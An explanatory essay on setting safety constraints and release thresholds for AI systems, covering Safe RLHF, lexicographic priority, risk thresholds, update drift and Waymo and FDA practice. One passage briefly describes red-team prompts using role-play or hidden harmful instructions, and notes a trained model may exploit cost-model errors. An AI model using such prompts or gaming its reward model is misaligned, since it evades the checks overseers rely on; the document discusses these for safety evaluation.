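Language models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is trained to earn a high reward. These comparisons can be difficult because annotators have to combine their judgements of helpfulness and harm into a single ranking. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

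Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University applied constrained reinforcement learning to this problem in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each response as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

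Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the safety data. The cost model gives harmful responses a positive number and harmless ones a negative number. Ideally, no response would have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they required only that the average cost stay below a limit. They set this limit at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

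The training procedure alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier:

ln(new λ) = ln(old λ) + α × old λ × (average cost − limit)

Here α sets the speed of adjustment, and the logarithm keeps λ positive. With α = 0.04 and λ = 1, an average cost one unit above the limit raises λ by about 4%. The language model then loses more reward for harmful responses. Once the average cost falls below the limit, λ shrinks and helpfulness counts for more again.

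Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. Human annotators judged 53.08% of its responses to their evaluation prompts harmful. After three rounds of training, 2.45% were judged harmful. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness. Elo is a system from chess that computes ratings from pairwise comparisons.

The researchers also trained models with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged this comparison, still preferred the model trained with the adjustable multiplier.

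This result is limited evidence against fixed weights. Where the duality gap is zero, constraints and weights give the same set of best trade-offs, so a fixed weight that the researchers didn't try might have done just as well. They tested no weights between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. The procedure has a clearer practical advantage, which is that it adjusts the weight during training, so engineers don't need a separate run for every value.

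### Successors to Safe RLHF

Later researchers have kept reward and cost separate. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that handle images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes enforcing the limit with a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training.

Multipliers can be unreliable, which is one reason to look for alternatives. Agnihotri (2025) writes in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* that Lagrangian methods often enforce constraints only weakly or oscillate, as the price did in the office example. His method for language models, MOPO, maximises a main objective while keeping the others above adjustable thresholds. He reports that it works on models with billions of parameters.

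Other methods change what the constraint applies to. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two that replace the limit on average cost. HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with a stated level of confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, so that many very safe responses can't so easily offset a few very harmful ones. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its answer. LARA would be part of the system a release team reviews, because the model could behave differently without it.

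### Priority without a multiplier

In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (October 2026) proposed a way to give one reward priority over others without a multiplier. They trained models on mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a primary reward, such as one for a correct mathematical answer, and one or two auxiliary rewards, such as a bonus for short answers.

A common training method generates several responses to the same prompt, rescales each reward to the same spread within that group, and adds the rewards up. This can give a trivial difference a large effect. Suppose all eight responses to a question are correct, but one is slightly longer and gets a length bonus 0.01 lower than the rest. Rescaling magnifies this difference, and the longer response scores −2.47. That is lower than the −1.87 each wrong response scores in another group, where four responses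 are correct with full length bonuses and four are wrong.

CONCUR changes the auxiliary scores only as much as needed to keep them from contradicting the primary reward. If one program passes 60% of its tests and another passes 80%, the second can't receive a lower length score than the first. If their original length scores were 1 and 0, CONCUR would give both 0.5. In its default version, responses with a perfect primary reward also receive equal auxiliary scores, so a correct mathematical answer no longer scores lower than a shorter correct one.

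Leng and colleagues tested two versions of CONCUR on three models. Averaged over 15 benchmarks, both scored between 4.4 and 5.7 points higher than GDPO, which rescales each reward and adds up the results. Removing the auxiliary rewards raised mathematics scores by more than 7 points but lowered writing scores by more than 4. CONCUR kept most of the improvement in mathematics, scored above GDPO on writing, and had a higher overall average than training without the auxiliary rewards.

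None of the rewards in these experiments measured safety. A team could try making safety the primary reward, but CONCUR would not let them set a threshold for it. CONCUR controls how training gives credit to responses within a group, and Leng and colleagues note that it does not constrain the trained model's average primary reward. A model trained this way could still cause 10 violations per 10,000 tasks.

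### Why a training constraint does not replace a release gate

A team that has trained its model under a safety constraint still needs a safety gate, because the constraint applies only to the prompts used in training, and users will send others. After the first round of Safe RLHF, researchers attacked the model and found prompts that exposed weaknesses the original data didn't cover. Some successful prompts asked the model to play a role, and others hid a harmful instruction among several harmless ones. The researchers added such prompts to the next round. Their training also covered only single exchanges, so it offered no assurance about long conversations, let alone about an agent that can delete files.

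A constraint on average cost also permits individual failures. Suppose nine safe responses each have a cost of −4 and a tenth, harmful response has a cost of +5. The average is −3.1, which satisfies the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used. Training could even lower the average by reducing the costs of the safe responses further, without fixing the harmful one.

The costs come from a model that makes mistakes. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified about 86% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Because it mislabels roughly one response in seven, its labels alone can't establish that a candidate causes fewer than 5 violations per 10,000 tasks. Training can also make this worse, because the language model may learn to exploit these errors.

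A release gate should therefore use prompts kept out of training and a judge other than the cost model. Dai and colleagues did something similar when they asked people to label the final model's responses. These people judged 2.45% of the responses harmful, or 245 per 10,000. The researchers had chosen many of the prompts to provoke harmful answers, so the rate in ordinary use would probably be lower, but a team would have to measure it separately.

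## Should safety come first in strict order?

Under a limit of 5 violations per 10,000 tasks, a candidate with 1 violation gets no credit for being safer than one with 4. Someone who cares most about safety may object that fewer severe violations are always better, and that no amount of office work makes up for one. A lexicographic order turns this view into a rule. It ranks candidates by severe violations first and compares their office work only when those are tied, just as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only when the first is the same.

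Let v be a candidate's violations per 10,000 tasks and s its task success. Candidate i ranks above candidate j if

vᵢ < vⱼ, or vᵢ = vⱼ and sᵢ > sⱼ

With more than two objectives, the first one on which the candidates differ decides.

D therefore ranks above C with 0.1 fewer violations, even though its task success is 18 points lower. The team would have to choose D even if it completed only 1% of its tasks. A candidate that refused every task would cause no violations, so it would rank above both.

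Exact ties are rare over many tasks, but rounding on a dashboard can create one and determine which version is released. Rounded to whole numbers, C and D both have 1 violation, and C wins.

### Can a score reproduce the order?

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued score can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. To see why, suppose such a score existed, and that for every possible violation rate there are two candidates, one with 60% task success and one with 78%. The second must score higher, so there is a gap between their scores. Both candidates at a lower violation rate must score above both candidates at a higher one, so the gaps for different rates never overlap.

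Every gap contains at least one fraction of whole numbers, so each violation rate would have its own fraction. Mathematicians have proved that a numbered list can include every fraction but not every real number between 0 and 10. There are therefore too few fractions for each rate to have its own, so the score can't exist.

Real teams choose from a short list of candidates, so a weighted sum with a large enough λ can reproduce the strict order. Here, any λ above 180 gives the same ranking as the strict order: D, C, B, incumbent, A. Adding a candidate can raise the λ required. For example, a version with 0.89 violations and 40% task success ranks above D in the strict order, but it ranks above D in the weighted sum only if λ exceeds 2,000.

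If its tests are finite, the team can also find a weight that reproduces the strict order for every possible candidate. If it tests each candidate on the same million tasks, two different violation rates are at least 0.01 per 10,000 apart, and task success can differ by at most 100 points. Any λ above 10,000 therefore gives the strict order. At that weight, one violation counts for more than failing all million tasks. A team that adopts strict priority because it refuses to weigh violations against failed tasks therefore makes the same choices as if it had used a weight this high.

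An infinite weight does not work. Every candidate with any violations would score minus infinity, so A would tie with D.

### Safety up to a threshold

The main fix is a thresholded lexicographic order, in which safety counts only up to a threshold and candidates that meet it are compared on the next objective. With a threshold of 5, the team replaces each violation rate v with the larger of v and 5 before comparing candidates. B, C, D and the incumbent then count as 5 and A counts as 10, so the first four tie on safety and B wins on task success.

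A hard gate with a limit of 5 gives the same answer. The two rules differ when no candidate passes. With a threshold of 0.5, a hard gate blocks every candidate, but the thresholded order still ranks them by their actual rates, with D first. The thresholded order only ranks candidates, so the team needs a separate rule for whether the top one may ship.

Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári studied ordered objectives in reinforcement learning in 1998. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed a more general family of methods. In one of them, the agent estimates how much of each reward every available action will eventually bring. It then chooses an action as follows:

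1. Find the best estimate for the first reward, and drop every action that falls short of it by more than a tolerance τ.
2. Do the same for the second reward among the actions that remain, and so on for any others.
3. Pick at random from the actions still left.

The tolerance is a distance from the best available option, so designers don't have to know beforehand how safe an agent can be. For the office agent, the lowest violation rate is D's 0.9. With a tolerance of 0.1, C is still eligible and is chosen. With a tolerance of 3.5, B is also eligible and is chosen instead. But one extreme candidate can change the result for the others. With the 3.5 tolerance, adding the candidate that refuses every task lowers the best rate to 0, so B is no longer eligible and C is chosen.

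Another of their methods is a form of constrained training that uses Lagrange multipliers. It trains the agent on the first reward and, more slowly, on the second, and penalizes it if the first reward falls more than the tolerance below the level already reached.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the first method learns a policy that is optimal in the strict order if τ is smaller than the smallest difference in value between any two actions and certain other conditions hold. Designers generally can't know that difference in advance. For larger tolerances, the long-run loss on the first reward is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ again discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 100 times τ, because the agent may use the tolerance at every step.

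The researchers compared their methods with three constrained-learning algorithms, running each one ten times in every environment. In one environment, agents crossed a grid with unsafe squares while random pushes moved them off course on about one step in ten. A version of the action-ranking method was the safest, but it earned no reward. Two versions of the multiplier method earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained-learning algorithms.

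In another environment, agents drove a car through a busy junction. All the algorithms crashed about as often as an agent that acted at random, but they learned to earn more reward for reaching the destination. Skalse and colleagues say their algorithms "fail gracefully" here, because they improve the second objective when the first is too difficult. This would be dangerous for a release team, because the driver has become more capable without becoming any safer.

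### EvoIdeator's reward

A reward can be called "lexicographic" without being lexicographic. *EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a small language model that learns to write research proposals, which another model checks against nine criteria. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, attention to risks and a sound method. Layout, writing, innovation and length are secondary. The paper says that lexicographic learning requires the primary objectives to be satisfied before the secondary ones count.

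However, if a proposal meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets, primary and secondary. The table compares this reward with a simple formula that does produce a lexicographic order based on the number of items met in each group.

| Primary items met | Secondary items met | EvoIdeator's reward | 5 × primary + secondary |
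|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A proposal that meets three primary items and all four secondary items gets a reward of 7, more than a proposal that meets all five primary items. If the model improves the first proposal to meet a fourth primary item, the reward drops to 4 because the secondary items stop counting. For the same reason, secondary items can't break ties among the best proposals. In the last column, each primary item is worth 5 points and the secondary items together are worth at most 4, so one primary item always outweighs all the secondary items.

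The switch probably had little effect on first drafts. When a separate judge scored the trained model's first drafts, 6% stated the problem well enough and 3% dealt adequately with risks. A draft can't meet four primary items without meeting at least one of these two, so at most 9% of drafts could have met four. For the rest, the reward was the number of items met out of all nine.

After one round of revision, the trained model did better than the original on all five primary items. Its proposals had an adequate method 58% of the time, against 39% for the original. They met the length requirement less often (18% against 33%), which the paper attributes to the priority on scientific rigour. But the model also improved on writing and innovation, which are secondary. The main experiments do not compare the reward with a plain sum, so they can't show that priority caused either the gains or the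 loss.

### Treating small differences as ties

A team that finds D's victory over C absurd might decide to treat small differences in safety as ties. Suppose it compares candidates in pairs. If their violation rates differ by more than 1 per 10,000, the safer one wins, and otherwise the one with higher task success wins. Consider three new candidates:

| Candidate | Severe violations per 10,000 tasks | Task success (%) |
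|---|---|---|
| X | 3.0 | 82 |
| Y | 2.2 | 80 |
| Z | 1.4 | 78 |

X and Y differ by only 0.8 violations, so X wins on task success. Y beats Z for the same reason. But X and Z differ by 1.6 violations, so Z beats X on safety, which makes the ranking circular.

Unlike the strict order, this rule breaks transitivity, one of the four conditions for expected utility, so no score can reproduce its ranking, however large the weights. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such rules, called lexicographic semiorders, in 1969 and found that some people's choices between gambles formed similar cycles.

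Which candidate a release team ships depends on the order in which it compares them. If it compares X with Y first and then the winner with Z, it ships Z. If it starts with Y and Z, it ships X, and if it starts with X and Z, it ships Y. A team that reviews one candidate at a time could replace Z with Y, Y with X and then X with Z again, following the rule at every step.

A fixed threshold avoids the cycle. With a threshold of 5, all three candidates pass and X wins. Rounding the violation rates to whole numbers also avoids it, and then Z wins with a rate of 1. The drawback of rounding is that rates of 1.49 and 1.51 count as different, while 1.51 and 2.49 count as equal.

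Comparing every candidate with the safest one, as Skalse and colleagues do with actions, also gives a single answer. Z has the lowest rate, so a tolerance of 1 admits anything up to 2.4. Y and Z remain, and Y wins. Without Z, however, X would have been within the tolerance and beaten Y.

### The objection from risk

Strict priority is easiest to defend when everyone knows the outcome of each choice. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that it fails when outcomes are uncertain. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, had raised the same objection to absolute moral prohibitions. Suppose it is wrong to punish someone known to be innocent, whatever good this would do. Courts are never completely certain of guilt. If any chance of innocence rules out punishment, they can't convict anyone. If the prohibition applies only when innocence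 is certain, it will almost never apply.

The remaining option is to prohibit an act absolutely if its probability of causing the forbidden harm is above a threshold, and to let large enough benefits justify the risk below it. But then two acts that are permissible separately may be forbidden together. With a threshold of 10%, two independent acts that each carry a 9% risk can each be allowed, yet the chance that at least one causes the harm is 1 − 0.91², or about 17%.

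Someone could answer that the threshold applies to the whole series of acts. Huemer replies with the example of a court system that convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is less than a thousandth of the threshold. Over millions of trials, the system will still almost certainly punish an innocent person, so applying the threshold to the whole series would forbid nearly any system of criminal justice in a large society.

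Limiting the risk to each individual also has strange results. Huemer imagines a soldier who has two ways to end a war, either of which would save far more lives than it takes. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant, or he can have a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. If nobody may face a risk above 10%, the soldier must not shoot the man but may destroy a city. A limit on each customer's risk would likewise allow a release to harm many customers, as long as no particular customer is likely to be among them.

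The same difficulty arises with the office agent. If the team sets a threshold of 1 in 500 for each task, all four candidates are below it, including A. But if violations are independent, even D has a 59% chance of causing at least one violation over 10,000 tasks, and over a million tasks at least one is practically certain. Whether D's risk is small enough to ignore depends on whether the team considers one task or the whole release.

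### Replies

Defenders of strict priority have several answers. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, the philosopher Martin Smith describes a form of expected utility that gives each outcome a list of numbers instead of one. A death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). The decision-maker takes the probability-weighted average of each position, then compares options by the first average and uses the second only to break ties.

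Putting safety first in strict order avoids the problem with infinite weights. A doctor choosing between medicines with a 20% and a 1% chance of a fatal reaction can prefer the second, whereas infinite weights would make both equally bad. But the doctor still couldn't drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache tablets if the trip had a one in 100 million chance of killing someone.

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) argues that strict priorities can still guide decisions under risk. As Smith explains, Lee-Stronach's approach leaves out any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, which may vary with the moral stakes and the time available. Smith instead puts the threshold in the decision rule, so that the decision-maker can reconsider a discarded risk when new evidence makes it more likely.

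The result then depends on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Smith imagines a pile of 10 million identical pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. If a risk of 1 in 5 million is small enough to ignore, it seems acceptable to give a friend a pill from the pile. But every other pill is just as unlikely to be chosen, so if the outcomes are listed pill by pill, the rule ignores all of them, leaving nothing to compare. Smith's solution is to ignore outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, rather than merely improbable.

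A release team could make this mistake with categories of harm. Suppose A's 10 violations per 10,000 tasks fall into ten categories, with one violation in each. If the team ignores any category with fewer than 2 violations per 10,000 tasks, A appears to have none. A team that sets a limit for each category therefore also needs a limit on the total.

*Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends strict priority with ordinary expected utility. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) works through a version in which minor benefits have a ceiling. Saving a life is worth 10 units, and each additional cured headache adds less than the one before, so their total never reaches 10. Saving a life for certain therefore always comes first. But a 1% chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1 units, so curing enough headaches to be worth 5 units is better. Small risks still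 count, but they no longer dominate the decision.

The ceiling creates a new problem with adding up benefits. The value of a donor's second $1,000 to the headache charity depends on whether the headaches already cured still count. If they don't, the donor can appear to do more good by paying in instalments, because each payment is counted from zero. A release team that valued completed tasks this way could likewise make a large change look better by splitting it into several small releases.

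Huemer proposes replacing strict priority with a finite weight. If a harm that is sure to happen has weight W, a probability p of that harm has weight p × W. The weighted sum for the office agent does this when it multiplies the violation rate by λ. A very large W still gives safety great importance, but a large enough benefit can always outweigh a small enough risk.

### Strict priority in a release rule

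No finite test can prove that an agent's violation rate is exactly zero, so a team can't demand certainty before release. If it demands the lowest rate instead, it is left with D or an agent that refuses to work. A threshold on the rate is more practical, but it does not limit how many people the agent harms as its use grows. At 4 violations per 10,000 tasks, B causes 400 in a million tasks and 4,000 in 10 million.

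A team that cares about the total number of severe violations should therefore account for expected use when setting the threshold. If it expects 10 million tasks a year and will accept at most 100 severe violations, the limit is 0.1 per 10,000 tasks, which none of the four candidates meets. The team would then have to improve the agent or give it fewer tasks.

Strict priority is more workable for requirements that engineers can build into the system. Huemer grants that zero tolerance might be plausible when many actions have no chance of breaking the absolute rule. An agent without permission to delete customer records comes close to this, although a fault in the permission software could still allow deletions. Many candidates can meet such a requirement equally well, so task success can often decide between them. The team could make the lack of permission an absolute condition and set a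 threshold for the violations that remain possible.

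## Where should a safety threshold be set?

The office team's limit of 5 severe violations per 10,000 tasks equals the incumbent's rate. The team could instead choose a fixed rate, set the limit at zero, or base it on how well a human does the same work or on products already available elsewhere. The table compares the four candidates against each of these reference points, using invented figures for humans and a competitor.

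| Reference point | Highest rate allowed per 10,000 tasks | Candidates that pass | Version shipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate: at most 1,000 violations in 10 million tasks a year | 1 | C, D | C |
| Incumbent | 5 | B, C, D | B |
| Careful human worker | 2 | C, D | C |
| Competitor's agent | 12 | A, B, C, D | A |
| Zero | 0 | None | None |

The candidates' measurements are the same in every row, so the reference point alone determines whether the team ships A, B, C or nothing.

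### A fixed rate

A fixed rate limits the harm to people to a stated amount, however bad the current system or competing systems are. It also lets engineers know, before they start work, what they have to achieve.

A team that derived its threshold from a yearly total of violations has to lower it as use grows. A threshold can also become too lenient as technology improves. Once most agents cause 0.1 violations per 10,000 tasks, a limit of 1 no longer constrains them.

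A new field may not have an agreed threshold. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) describe in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* how the driverless taxi company Waymo approves new versions of its software, but they publish no numerical targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which metrics to use.

### The incumbent and the problem of drift

Comparing a new version with the current one protects existing users from a change for the worse. It is also practical, because the team can run both versions on the same tasks. But a dangerous current version sets a low standard, and a product's first version has no earlier one to compare with.

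A more gradual problem arises if the team tolerates small losses. Suppose it accepts any candidate whose rate is at most 0.5 violations per 10,000 tasks above the incumbent's. The first release raises the rate from 5 to 5.5, which becomes the new reference, and the second raises it to 6. After ten releases the rate is

5 + 10 × 0.5 = 10

This is A's rate. The team would have rejected A as the first candidate, yet it reached the same rate without breaking its rule.

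Researchers who test drugs call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick people the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved at least one of these and worsened neither by more than 5 percentage points.

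In one simulation, a policy that compared each proposed update only with the last approved version consistently let performance decline. Every update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures took turns getting worse. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points, so eight updates lowered both by 5.

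A fixed ceiling stops the drift. If the office team also rejects any candidate above 6 violations per 10,000 tasks, it can approve the first two of its ten small losses but not the third. But the ceiling doesn't protect improvements. If the team ships C, with 1 violation, a later candidate with 6 would still pass. The team needs both rules, and even then ten releases that each add 0.5 could take the rate from 1 back to 6.

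Another simulation shows the weakness of using only a fixed reference. The proposed updates improved at first, then alternately got worse and better. A policy that compared them only with the original version did about as badly as approving everything, because the original had become too easy to match. Comparing updates with the last approved version gave the best average performance here, although that policy had failed when the updates steadily got worse.

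Feng and colleagues' own policies require a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. Under this rule, once the office team had shipped C, it could never approve a rate above 1.5. The policies prevented drift in the simulations, but they also slowed progress. When each proposal was a large improvement, one of the policies ended with a version that was on average 4% worse than the one reached by comparing each proposal only with the last approved version. A team might also have good reasons to go above 1.5, for example if customers wanted an agent that could do much more work.

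These policies also limit how often they approve a bad change by chance, since that risk grows with the number of tests. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that this protection assumes the data don't change over time. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, the protection worked poorly when changing conditions altered which version was better. They suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

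### Human performance

A human baseline protects people who would otherwise rely on a human for the same work. It is the natural reference point for driving, and two regulations use it. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers cars that don't need a person to take over. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025), both regulations define an unreasonable risk as one that is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle."

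This baseline is stricter than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. But the definition contains no number. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to define the criteria for acceptable remaining risk. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues write in *Risk Management Core* (2024) that nobody has specified what level of risk is reasonable for automated driving.

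Waymo (2020) explained why "as safe as a human" is hard to measure. A driving test is too easy because it covers basic skills in normal traffic, not what a driver does just before a crash. Counting only the crashes that drunk, tired or distracted people cause would compare the software with drivers at their worst. Waymo chose a "nominal safe driver" instead. To estimate how often such a driver crashes, it needed data from roads and conditions like those its cars would face. But crash records differ in how they describe severity and include few of the worst crashes.

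A human baseline can also be too low. If an AI system could easily be made ten times safer than a careful person, the baseline gives its makers no reason to do so. It also doesn't measure how mistakes are distributed. A thousand office workers make different mistakes on different days, while a fault in one agent can delete records for many customers at once.

A company that compares only total harm can also approve a system that makes some people safer by putting others at greater risk. Some people consider automated driving acceptable if it causes less harm overall than human driving, a standard called a positive risk balance. Suppose human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year. If automated cars would injure 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians, the total would fall from 100 to 70, but injuries to pedestrians would rise by half.

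The definition in the two regulations refers to the "overall level of risk" for occupants and other road users, which could allow such an exchange. Nolte and colleagues report that Philip Koopman and William Widen, who study the safety of automated vehicles, object to judging safety by net harm alone. Nolte and colleagues agree that harm can include more than physical injury, but reply that existing definitions of risk already allow for this.

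One remedy is to set a separate limit for each group, in this case a rule that injuries to pedestrians may not exceed 20. But this rule would keep human drivers on the road and leave 30 more people injured each year. Someone who defends using the total could add that most people are passengers at some times and pedestrians at others, so many who face the added risk also benefit. That argument is weaker for people who rarely travel by car.

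### What is already available elsewhere

A team can also ask whether a candidate adds to the harm that existing products cause. If anyone can get the same dangerous information from a rival model, refusing to provide it may prevent little harm. Some AI laboratories therefore consider what competitors have released in their safety policies.

The argument is much weaker for accidents. If the office agent deletes a customer's records, the customer is harmed even if a competitor's agent might have done the same. Comparing products can also let violation rates drift upward across companies. Suppose two companies each allow themselves 0.5 more violations per 10,000 tasks than the other. If one is at 10, the other can release a version at 10.5, and the first can then release one at 11.

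US law uses this kind of reference point for many medical devices. A manufacturer can get permission to sell a device by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether the two are close enough, so the manufacturer can't point to any rival and declare its own device acceptable.

### Zero

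If the threshold is zero, nobody is exposed to harm that a company has decided to tolerate, and the team avoids an uncomfortable argument about how many violations are acceptable. But no finite test can confirm that a useful agent meets this threshold.

Nolte and colleagues distinguish absolute safety, which means no risk, from relative safety, which means a risk low enough to tolerate. Engineers usually mean the second, while dictionaries and everyday speech often suggest the first. A car that drove with extreme caution to avoid all risk would make it hard for its passengers to get anywhere. Since developers can't foresee every situation, a law requiring absolute safety could leave them unsure of what was legal or keep automated cars off the road.

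A threshold of zero is more realistic if it covers only some cases. UN Regulation 157 limits it to collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and allows for the others that will remain. For the office agent, the team could similarly require zero deletions in a fixed set of known situations, such as when a customer has explicitly forbidden them, and set a maximum deletion rate for all other situations.

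### Weighing costs below a limit

British safety law combines a limit with a trade-off. It requires companies to make many risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Regulators treat risks above a certain level as intolerable, whatever the benefit. Below that level, the company must still reduce the risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. The Court of Appeal set out this test in 1949, in a case about a miner's death. The test deliberately favours safety, because companies must take even precautions that cost slightly more than they are worth.

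The office team can apply the same reasoning. Suppose it treats more than 5 violations per 10,000 tasks as intolerable, which rules out A. Of the remaining candidates, B completes the most tasks. The team then asks what it would cost to be safer:

| Change | Violations avoided per 10,000 tasks | Additional failed tasks | Failed tasks per violation avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| B to C | 3 | 300 | 100 |
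| C to D | 0.1 | 1,800 | 18,000 |

Suppose the team considers one severe violation as bad as 50 failed tasks. If it used this weight without a limit, it would ship A. With the limit but no preference for safety, it would ship B, because moving from B to C adds 100 failed tasks for each violation avoided. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the team must accept up to 150 failed tasks to avoid a violation, so it has to ship C but not D.

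*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) takes a similar two-stage approach. In the first stage, a system that breaks any fixed requirement fails without further evaluation. Evaluators then judge how likely and how severe other failures would be, since here they may need to balance safety against cost or performance.

The weak point of this approach is the cost estimate. The company usually knows the most about what a precaution would cost, and it gains if the figure looks high. The term "grossly disproportionate" is also vague. With a factor of 1.5 instead of 3, the team would accept only 75 failed tasks per violation and could ship B.

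A simple threshold also involves a trade-off, though a less visible one than ALARP's. A team that sets the limit at 5 instead of 1 ships B instead of C, accepting three more severe violations in exchange for 300 more completed tasks. A critic could conclude that constraints have no moral advantage over weights, because both accept some harm in exchange for a benefit.

Defenders of thresholds can accept this and still argue that a threshold changes who makes the trade-off and when. A team that weighs safety separately for each candidate does so when it already has a promising product, a launch date and perhaps a competitor to beat. A team that set its limit a year earlier did so without knowing which candidate the limit would block. If it also published the limit, customers could object before anyone was harmed, and outsiders could notice if the team later changed it.

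This is a good argument for choosing early and in public, but it applies to weights as well. A team could publish λ = 2 a year in advance and keep to it, although outsiders would find a weight harder to check than a threshold. Neither should stay fixed forever, since the team may learn that a violation does more harm than it thought. The team can make revisions between reviews, when no candidate's approval depends on them.

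### Waymo's release process

Waymo uses several reference points at once. It requires a review before it makes any safety-relevant software update, expands into a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

The company's process was already fairly detailed in 2020, when its cars had driven 74,000 miles without a human driver. Before each launch, it set performance criteria, giving the most weight to the most severe crashes, and checked each criterion separately. Experts then used their judgement to combine the results, and a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams settled the most important safety questions.

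Favarò and colleagues, who all work at Waymo, describe the later version of this process. It has twelve criteria:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed hazards and reduced those above a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit weaknesses, and what harm they could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that have not |
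| Collision avoidance | How well the software handles conflicts that other road users start, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity, compared with humans and earlier releases |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars, compared with target rates |
| Rules of the road | Scores on test scenarios and rates of violations |
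| Vulnerable road users | Performance near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Behaviour in situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff review and resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor cars on the road and can suspend the service |

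The model driver used to judge collision avoidance is sober and looking at the danger. For predicted collision risk, Waymo compares a candidate with human drivers and also checks whether it is worse than earlier releases. The second check can reveal a decline that a human baseline would miss, because a new version could be much less safe than the previous one and still be safer than a person. The separate criterion for vulnerable road users addresses the main objection to a positive risk balance. Waymo gathers results about these groups from all the other criteria, so good results for passengers can't easily hide a problem for pedestrians.

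Each evaluation method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets before the evaluation and makes the final release decision.

Waymo's committee and board judge the twelve results together. Waymo doesn't add them into a score, because it has no reliable way to express such different risks in one number. It also doesn't require a pass on all twelve or rank them in a strict order. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that a single failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable, although single events have blocked deployments in the past.

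This allows the board to reject a candidate with several small problems, none of which would fail a gate on its own, and to approve a candidate that misses a target. Because the targets are set in advance, the board has to acknowledge any miss openly within the company. But the public can't see the numbers, so it can't tell how often the board makes exceptions or how large they are.

The board also decides how a new version may be used. It can limit the total mileage, exclude dense fog, start with a few cars or allow more driving in one city than another. The office team could likewise ship B for at most 100,000 tasks while it learned more. At B's rate of 4 severe violations per 10,000 tasks, this would limit the expected number to 40, but it wouldn't lower the rate for anyone who used B.

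### The FDA's change control plans

Medical software shows how a regulator can approve a rule for future changes instead of reviewing each one. A US manufacturer normally needs new permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress made an exception for changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. The FDA edition of December 2024 explains in detail what the manufacturer has to fix in advance:

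- **Description of modifications:** a limited list of specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will apply to every device or only to some.
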